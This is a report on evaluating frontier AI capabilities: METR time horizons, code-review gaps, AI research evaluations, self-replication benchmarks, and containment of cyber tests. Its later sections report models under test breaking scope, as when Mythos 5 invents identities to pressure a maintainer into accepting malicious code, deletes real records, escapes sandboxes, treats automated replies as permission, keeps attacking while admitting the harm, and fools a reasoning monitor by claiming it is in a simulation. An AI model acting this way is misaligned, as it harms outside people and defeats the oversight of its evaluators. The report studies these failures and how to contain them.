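Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded the same day in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He called the result a significant step up. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying it isn't proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also wrote that it isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

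Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He based this partly on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters, and noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. This is a reasonable way to use the test, because an agency that regularly deals with real networks can judge how common weak ones are, which Zero Energy can't show. His claim also concerns only some networks, so it could be true even if the models would fail against a well-defended company.

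His forecast for open-weight models is also fairly cautious. He cited AISI's estimate that they trail the frontier by four to six months, and expected them to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. AISI's July comparison on The Last Ones had suggested that GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. Even that longer gap, counted from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November, would end by the middle of 2027.

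Haigh advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also told them to remove unnecessary internet access, fix flaws in exposed systems within hours rather than days, and watch continuously for intruders. According to Diario TI, he thinks that attacks by these models would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. Zero Energy had no defenders, so it couldn't test whether defenders would react in time.

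## Software, AI research and self-replication

A hacking test is easy to score because the model either recovers the password or doesn't. Much of the other work a model might do on its own is harder to score. A program can run correctly and still be too badly written for a team to use, and a research paper can report hundreds of experiments without answering its question. Tests of autonomous work therefore depend heavily on who or what judges the result, as well as on how realistic the task is.

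In 2024 METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could do dangerous work by itself. The protocol's threat model was an AI system that can carry out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without people being the bottleneck. The system need not have escaped or have its own goals, since a person could steal its weights and direct it. METR left out models that are dangerous only because of the advice they give people, which is the main risk the biology tests address.

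### Measuring tasks by human time

METR wanted a test that a small team could complete in about a month for a few million dollars, with a score that would rise smoothly as models improved. It grouped tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks about four times as long as the level before. Evaluators average a model's success rate within each level and add the averages together. If the total is s, the model's "horizon" in hours is

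H = 4ˢ ÷ 60.

METR illustrated the formula with invented models, including these two:

| Time a person needs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 97% | 70% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 95% | 60% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 85% | 50% |
| 4 to 16 hours | 70% | 40% |
| 16 to 64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64 to 256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Total (s) | 4.47 | 3.70 |
| Horizon (H) | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

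Model A's horizon is almost three times as long as Model B's, but Model A completes no tasks that take more than 16 hours, while Model B completes a fifth of the longest tasks. Perhaps few real models have a profile like Model B's, but if the threat model involves very long tasks, an evaluator who saw only the horizons would wrongly judge Model A to be more dangerous.

METR offered one deliberately cautious threshold, below which a catastrophic risk above 0.1% seemed unlikely: a horizon of one hour. It didn't feel able to defend any threshold for higher scores, and it expected developers who reached a worrying score to pause and build better tests. By METR's later method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. The two methods differ, but newer models are so far past an hour that this threshold no longer offers any reassurance about them.

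The later method comes from Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper. It defines the time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the human time *t* to the model's probability of success *p*. It can be written as

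p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The number *b* sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than they do. Its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone planning an attack that needed only tasks from the third it always completed could rely on the model, but the horizon wouldn't show which tasks those were.

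METR's task times also come from people who, like new employees, know little about each task beforehand. An employee who already knew the project would be faster, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of that employee's work.

METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs.

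METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so these exact values are out of date. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite was close to saturation.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's January table lists an early GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes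 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, so part of that increase probably took little improvement. The problem matters less for current models, whose horizons are well beyond 30 minutes.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and presented evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks make it easier to tell strong models apart. The open-ended tasks address another weakness of the earlier suite, which contained only tasks that a program could mark.

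### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automated tests with human review of the same code. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real requests for fixes or new features from two large open-source projects. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for each. The model could not see the developers' tests, and 38% of its attempts passed them. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and found none that the project could have added to its code without further work.

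That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because 11 of the 15 had already failed the tests. The reviewers' judgments differed from the test results only for the other four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. One didn't implement the core function correctly, although it had passed every test. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four.

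Four attempts is a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the maintainers who decide which changes the projects accept. The comparison is still useful because it separates the realism of the task from the realism of the scoring. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about an hour, so a success rate of 38% on issues averaging 1.3 hours is roughly what its benchmark results would predict. Using real projects made little difference to the model's score when a program did the marking, but the score dropped sharply when people judged the code.

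METR (2026) made a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 human-checked issues from 12 open-source Python projects. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, who reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the issues. Five models wrote the solutions, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each solution.

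The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so human judgement is evidently a noisy standard too. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

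The adjustment is fair if the maintainers were as strict with AI-written solutions as with human ones. Hiding who wrote each solution makes this more likely, although the maintainers may have recognised some that their projects had already merged.

METR doesn't claim the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a solution after reviewers comment. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the complaints about style. The study found weak signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that had led the field at release.

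Automatic tests can also be too harsh. OpenAI notes that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a valid solution that works differently. METR had maintainers review failed solutions to 27 issues and found a valid solution for only one of them, but the sample was small, and Epoch AI now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed". In a dangerous-capability evaluation, harsh tests are more worrying than lenient ones because they can hide a real capability.

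How much the maintainers' complaints matter depends on the threat model. An attacker who needs a program to work only once has little use for documentation or tidy formatting, so automatic tests may be close to the right standard. But some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which would matter to an attacker too. Code quality matters more if the concern is AI systems speeding up AI research, because researchers keep building on existing code.

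In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam criticises METR's time horizons more broadly. Evaluators need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so their suites favour clear-cut work and leave out much of what makes real jobs messy. Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest. METR's own comparisons support part of this argument. But they show a gap in how often code was ready to use, and can't establish how much shorter a realistic horizon would be, because a model whose solution needs 26 minutes of repair has still done much of the work.

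### Research without an answer key

AI research is even harder than software to grade automatically, because much of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. Most tests of AI research avoid this problem by giving a model a number to improve, such as the training speed of a small language model. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers for peer review, which is unreliable. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

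Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Because neither submission had been published, the agents couldn't have memorised the findings or looked them up.

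Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for its experiments and full access to the web. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. The human authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets, often hand-picked or artificial, and gave up on the ambitious ones within hours. One agent tried a few signals inside the prediction model and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called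 "a huge leap".

A program that checked whether the code ran and the results were reproducible would probably have passed most of this work. The faults were in which experiments the agents chose and what they concluded from them. Judging how serious these faults were required someone who knew the question well.

Each agent could have a separate copy of the model review its draft, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues warn against concluding that an AI reviewer could therefore take over the grading, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

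The study has obvious weaknesses. It covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged weak negative results. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. On the other hand, the agents got an extra day and a chance to make the writing clearer, which should have helped them.

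An inadequate scaffold is another possible explanation. Kirgis and colleagues had to patch a bug in theirs that repeatedly crashed the sessions. But when they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, they saw many of the same failures, so the scaffold is unlikely to be the main cause. This agent did find a real dataset of the right kind, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly. It is uncertain whether a stronger model would fail in the same way. The researchers could not test Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

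METR's November update had similar findings. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its employees considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because the tasks and judges were different, these findings make it less likely that Kirgis and colleagues' result came from two unlucky questions or two harsh graders.

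A model that fails at independent research can still speed up research. METR also spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses its own models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. People remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants. The 1.9 figure comes from benchmark scores, which may overstate practical gains. But if the threat model is AI progress that outruns safety work, a shadow evaluation could miss much of the danger, because it tests whether a model can write a good paper alone. It better fits the fear that AI systems will develop their successors without people.

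### Self-replication in parts

Some tasks are too dangerous to run as a whole. If a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there, its developer might be unable to shut it down. Letting a model try this on the open internet would be irresponsible, because a success would be the harm that evaluators want to prevent. AISI's benchmark RepliBench, released in 2025, divides self-replication into component abilities and tests each one separately.

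The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it there. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results on 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require carrying out several steps in a row without being noticed. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and to keep their access afterwards.

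A score above 60% is compatible with that judgement because it averages results from separate tasks. A model could score 60% by always completing 60% of the tasks and never completing the rest, but it would then fail on any route that required one of the rest. A model with some chance of success at every stage would still face compounding errors.

Separate tests also give the model a fresh start each time. In a real attempt, it would have to keep track of what it had obtained earlier, and a mistake at one stage might lead a company to close the model's account at the next. Joining the parts can itself be difficult, as it was in AISI's plasmid design tests.

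As with question sets, low scores on component tasks are more informative than high ones, but only if the model has no help and no other way to complete the whole task. In METR's 2024 threat model, a person may have stolen the weights and started the system, so a model's inability to obtain its own weights would offer little reassurance.

High scores on every component would not show that the model could complete the whole task. For the models of mid-2025, a rise in scores at the later stages would have been more alarming than an equal rise in the average, because those stages still limited what the models could do. Reporting only the average would have hidden this difference. None of these scores measures whether a model would try to replicate itself without instructions, and AISI had seen no evidence of a model doing so.

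AISI's judgement covers models released up to October 2025 and shouldn't be applied to newer ones. During 2026, models went from completing half of The Last Ones to taking over Zero Energy in every finished run. Neither range tested self-replication, but both required models to gain access to machines and carry out long sequences of actions, which self-replication also requires.

Evaluators could learn more by joining the components together in a closed simulation, as AISI does with its cyber ranges. They could then test whether a model can get from one stage to the next, without having to give it access to real systems. But a simulated bank or cloud company has only the checks that the evaluators thought to include, so the test still wouldn't show whether real companies would notice the model and stop it.

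## Tests connected to the live internet

Zero Energy ran offline, whereas real attackers can download tools, read about the products they encounter and research their target's employees. A model that breaks into a network without the internet could presumably also do so with it, but a model that fails may have lacked only a manual or program that anyone could have downloaded.

When a test is connected to the internet, the model can also harm people who never agreed to take part, and the test environment varies from day to day as websites and software change. In the summer of 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or organisations. AISI had connected its test on purpose, but the connections in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases were unintended.

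### AISI's deliberate connection

In July, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI allowed internet access so that the models could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

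In 10 of the 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates come from one difficult task, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so they are weak evidence of how often either model would do this elsewhere.

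In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

AISI identifies several errors in its own design. It gave the models access mainly for downloading tools, but didn't tell them what else they could or couldn't do online. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions did list the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to conclude that solving the task required going beyond its limits. This can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes crossed the limits even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

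AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and contained the incident within about an hour.

The internet connection also let separate runs influence each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Evaluators usually count repeated runs as independent attempts. If a run can leave useful material online, a later success may depend partly on that material, and the success rate no longer measures what a model can do from a fresh start.

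### Connections nobody intended

In separate tests by Irregular, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error connected them. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain by coincidence, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website. It also found login details and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI described the incident in August, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was not finished.

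Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents. A fourth, from January, came to light in August in a set of transcripts the search had missed. All four occurred in capture-the-flag tests built by the same outside partner, with the same false statement that there was no internet access.

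| Model | Consequence | How the model treated the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised the company as real, but assumed it was in scope because it shared the fictional target's name |
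| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Had tried to abandon the task and been unable to |

The first three incidents took place in six of 141,000 runs. This proportion doesn't measure how often a connected model does harm, because the total includes every run in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

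SC Media's commentary on these cases, *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. When several developers rely on the same environment, one mistake can affect all of them. The commentary also reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the activity until someone told them. These two organisations evidently weren't watching closely, so a cyber range without defenders may be less unrealistic than evaluators often suggest.

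OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, also in July, was instead a failure of isolation. Agents escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Whether the models thought the targets were real

Anthropic first explained its incidents as operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. This was plausible because the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in a later analysis, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Kumari dates the analysis to 9 September in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

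Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real. Researchers also restarted the model from points in the original run with clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. It became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

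AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The model was working from a summary of its earlier progress, and they edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

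After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

A mistaken belief can't fully explain this behaviour, because the model attacked under conditions in which it correctly described the harm when asked. An evaluator who had only asked questions would have expected it to stop. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubt that a model's answers predict an agent's actions seems justified here. However, this finding is about what the model tends to do rather than what it can do.

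Five of the other six models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question's wording. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

Mythos 5 looks more unusual in Anthropic's own replays of the AISI incident than in AISI's. Kumari reports that it started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The starting point may explain part of the difference between the two sets of replays, because AISI restarted the models when the malicious code was ready to submit, and models may be more likely to continue an attack than to begin one.

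### When a model recognises the test

All these replays were simulations, so a model could also recognise that it was in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that didn't show the gap, may have held back partly because it suspected someone was testing its behaviour.

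Removing every clue from a test environment is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed environment, on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

The same problem affects AISI's September test of supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. AISI gave models cybersecurity tasks in a fully simulated setting and recorded whether they attacked simulated targets outside the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

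Astra often asked for permission first, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results, since Astra might have behaved differently if it hadn't noticed signs that the targets were fake.

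Anthropic had the same difficulty when it rebuilt parts of its incidents as simulations. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

This uncertainty weakens evidence about behaviour more than evidence about capability. A model that completes an attack on a simulated network has shown the skill needed for that attack, whatever it thought about the target, though a model that fails may have been holding back. It is harder to tell whether a model would attack real people if it recognises the simulation, since it might attack only because it knows nobody will suffer, or refrain only because it suspects a test.

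Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating an attack as important evidence of a problem even when the model says the situation is simulated. They point out that Mythos 5 said this in July about a situation involving real people, and that some models say it in ordinary use. This is a good reason not to dismiss attacks in simulations, but it doesn't help evaluators interpret good behaviour, which could still come from the model recognising the test.

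### Keeping a test contained

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. It could then resume most of its evaluations. Evaluators must now justify internet access for each test instead of having it by default.

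Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy, and they reduce realism only slightly, since a hired security tester would also receive a list of permitted targets. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. But in AISI's September test, Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) therefore maintains that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

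Evaluators could replace the live internet with a stored collection of web pages. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* describes a large collection of this kind, which OpenAI now uses to train its most advanced models. In an evaluation, a model could still read documentation, and results would be easier to compare because every model would have the same pages. But the model would lose access to anything published after the copy was made, and to services and people that respond to what it does.

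How much this matters depends on the threat model. For an attack inside a simulated company network, a model probably needs the internet mostly for manuals and tools, so a stored collection of these could make up for much of what an offline test leaves out. If the threat involves deceiving people online, evaluators also have to simulate the people, as AISI did in September, and strong models may notice the simulation.

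An offline copy also depends on good isolation. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI had its strongest models try to break out of the new setup, and some escaped their sandboxes through a series of software bugs. OpenAI has since contributed fixes to the software involved. It considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still require outside connections.

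Evaluators can instead limit a model's internet access to a short list of destinations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the three US agencies recommend a strict list in voluntary practices published on 16 October, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. A model can then download current tools from real sites, but the builders have to guess in advance what an attacker would look for, so the test can't show whether the model would have found help from a source they didn't expect.

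A list of approved sites may also be too crude. Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code on GitHub, which hosts much software that a tester might legitimately want. Letting models download from GitHub but not post there would have blocked that route, but it would also have hidden what they would have tried.

Live monitoring preserves more realism, because the model can act freely until someone or something stops it. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, too long for people to monitor without help, so software has to pick out the moments that need human attention. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when tested on these incidents. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's mistaken claims that everything was simulated.

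Stopping a run also prevents evaluators from learning whether the model would have returned to a permitted route and solved the task, so counting every stopped run as a failure would understate its capability. Preventing harm still has to come first. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and to use login credentials that they can quickly revoke.

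Keeping good records doesn't make a test less realistic, but records only help after something has gone wrong. SC Media suggests that an evaluator who discovers a configuration error three months after a test should be able to tell a customer whether that customer's runs were affected. This requires a record of the software version, the settings, who approved them and any later changes. Anthropic had the transcript of its January incident but didn't find it until August, when it was gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR.

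## What whole-task tests cost to build and run

Whole-task tests were expensive even before AISI added live monitoring and tighter internet controls. Evaluators have published figures for many parts of the work, some in dollars and others in hours or months, so nobody can simply add them up.

### Building the test

Irregular spent six months building FrontierCyber, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*. Engadget reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra then solved on its first try. AISI had help from SpecterOps and the NCSC. Estimating the dollar cost of either test would require knowing how many people worked on it.

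*AgentSynth* (2025) reports that the 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work in a simulated software company, took 3,000 person-hours to build, or about 17 hours each. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement for people to attempt its tasks, offers $100 an hour. At that rate, each task would cost about $1,700 to build, compared with roughly $50 for a WMDP question. *AgentSynth* assumes at most $25 an hour, because graduate students create many such datasets, and a task would still cost about $430 at that rate. The lower rate is less realistic for a task that needs a hardened company network, which few students could design.

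Building one whole-task test doesn't necessarily make the next one easy. Ilott and Leung report in *Our First Year* that AISI's first test suites took thousands of hours. Pencharz and colleagues found that little of the work on a long-form rubric carried over to a new task. To test hacking, AISI at first adapted ready-made public capture-the-flag challenges. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI began building its own ranges instead because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

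Finished tests also need repairs. Within a year of publishing its original suite of 170 tasks, METR had removed 15 and changed another 53, or 40% in total (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It generally did so because the task descriptions were confusing, models could easily cheat, or the scoring contained errors.

### Paying people for comparison

Human baselines can cost more than all the computing. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. At the advertised rate of $100 an hour, that time would have cost about $250,000, before bonuses of up to $150 an hour. The estimate is rough because METR's own employees did the shortest tasks and the advertised rate may not have applied to every contractor.

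Much of that time didn't produce a usable measurement, because METR generally bases its task times on successful attempts, and people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. METR therefore needed almost nine hours of work for each success. Longer tasks cost more. At $100 an hour, one attempt at a task that takes a working month (167 hours) would cost $16,700, and each success would cost more than twice that if fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. This helps explain why METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more in January 2026.

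The expense of human baselines also made the tasks less realistic. Real work is often less forgiving than the tasks Kwa and colleagues used. They acknowledge that very few of these tasks punish a single mistake, partly because tasks that do would have made the baselines more expensive.

Paying people doesn't guarantee their best effort either. METR's contractors could earn more by quickly abandoning a hard task for another. Measured by METR's usual method, the contractors had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, which makes it a poor standard for deciding whether a model has overtaken people.

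*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of computer-based biology tasks, paid expert biologists $200 per finished task, with a five-hour limit. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in AI research, paid each of its 24 experts to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, a total of 96 to 384 hours. Evaluators could save money by giving people a shorter test than they give the models, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for biological and chemical evaluations, cautions that the results may then be less comparable.

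### Running it

Computing is cheap by comparison, at least for the hacking tests. According to Help Net Security, the median run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At METR's basic rate, $168 would pay for less than two hours of a contractor's time. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices.

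A set of puzzles isn't necessarily cheaper to run. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per puzzle on the ones that both it and GLM-5.2 solved every time. At that price, AISI's set of 70 would cost about $1,060, slightly more than ten runs of the range. The real total could be higher, since harder puzzles probably use more tokens. For that money, though, the puzzles test a model on 70 separate problems rather than one network.

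Better models can be cheaper to test. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on FrontierCyber cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. A weak model may cost more because it keeps trying until its budget runs out.

Each new model adds grading costs. Irregular uses programs for mechanical checks, human experts for judgement and a scoring agent that reads the transcripts. For long-form tasks, AISI has two experts grade five passing plans per task. FrontierCyber also has recurring costs beyond grading, because Irregular must rerun older models to compare them fairly with new ones and someone has to report each newly discovered flaw to the product's maker.

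Trials with people can cost far more to run. The eight-week biology trial offered 153 people 39 four-hour sessions each, or nearly 24,000 hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, which is not the trial's actual rate, participants' time alone would cost about $480,000. A trial with 440 people per group, large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate, would need about 137,000 hours. Some human studies cost much less. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding study, paid 45 participants about $40 each and spent another $480 on software subscriptions. The biology trial needed so much time because its tasks took weeks, including time for cells to grow that a larger budget could not shorten.

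| Cost | Published figures | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Six months for FrontierCyber, five for Zero Energy | Size and pay of the teams |
| Expert labour | Over $200,000 for WMDP, 3,000 hours for TheAgentCompany | Later repairs |
| Infrastructure | Equipped laboratory for the eight-week biology trial | Price of equipment, materials and space |
| Human baselines | 2,529 hours for METR, $200 per finished task for *ABC-Bench* | Recruitment and checks for cheating |
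| Grading | Two experts for five plans per long-form task | Experts' pay and the cost of writing the rubric |
| Computing | $168 and $429 per median successful run on Zero Energy | Test runs during construction |
| Security | AISI's pause in its highest-risk cyber tests after July 2026 | Price of new controls and of delayed results |

### Spreading the cost over models

Evaluators can spread the building cost over every model they test before saturation, so

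cost per model = (building cost ÷ number of models) + running cost per model.

AISI tested 16 models in its first year, according to Ilott and Leung. Spread over those models alone, every thousand hours spent building tests comes to about 63 hours per model. Testing more models with the same suites would lower that figure, but models improve so quickly that a test can usefully compare only a limited number of them.

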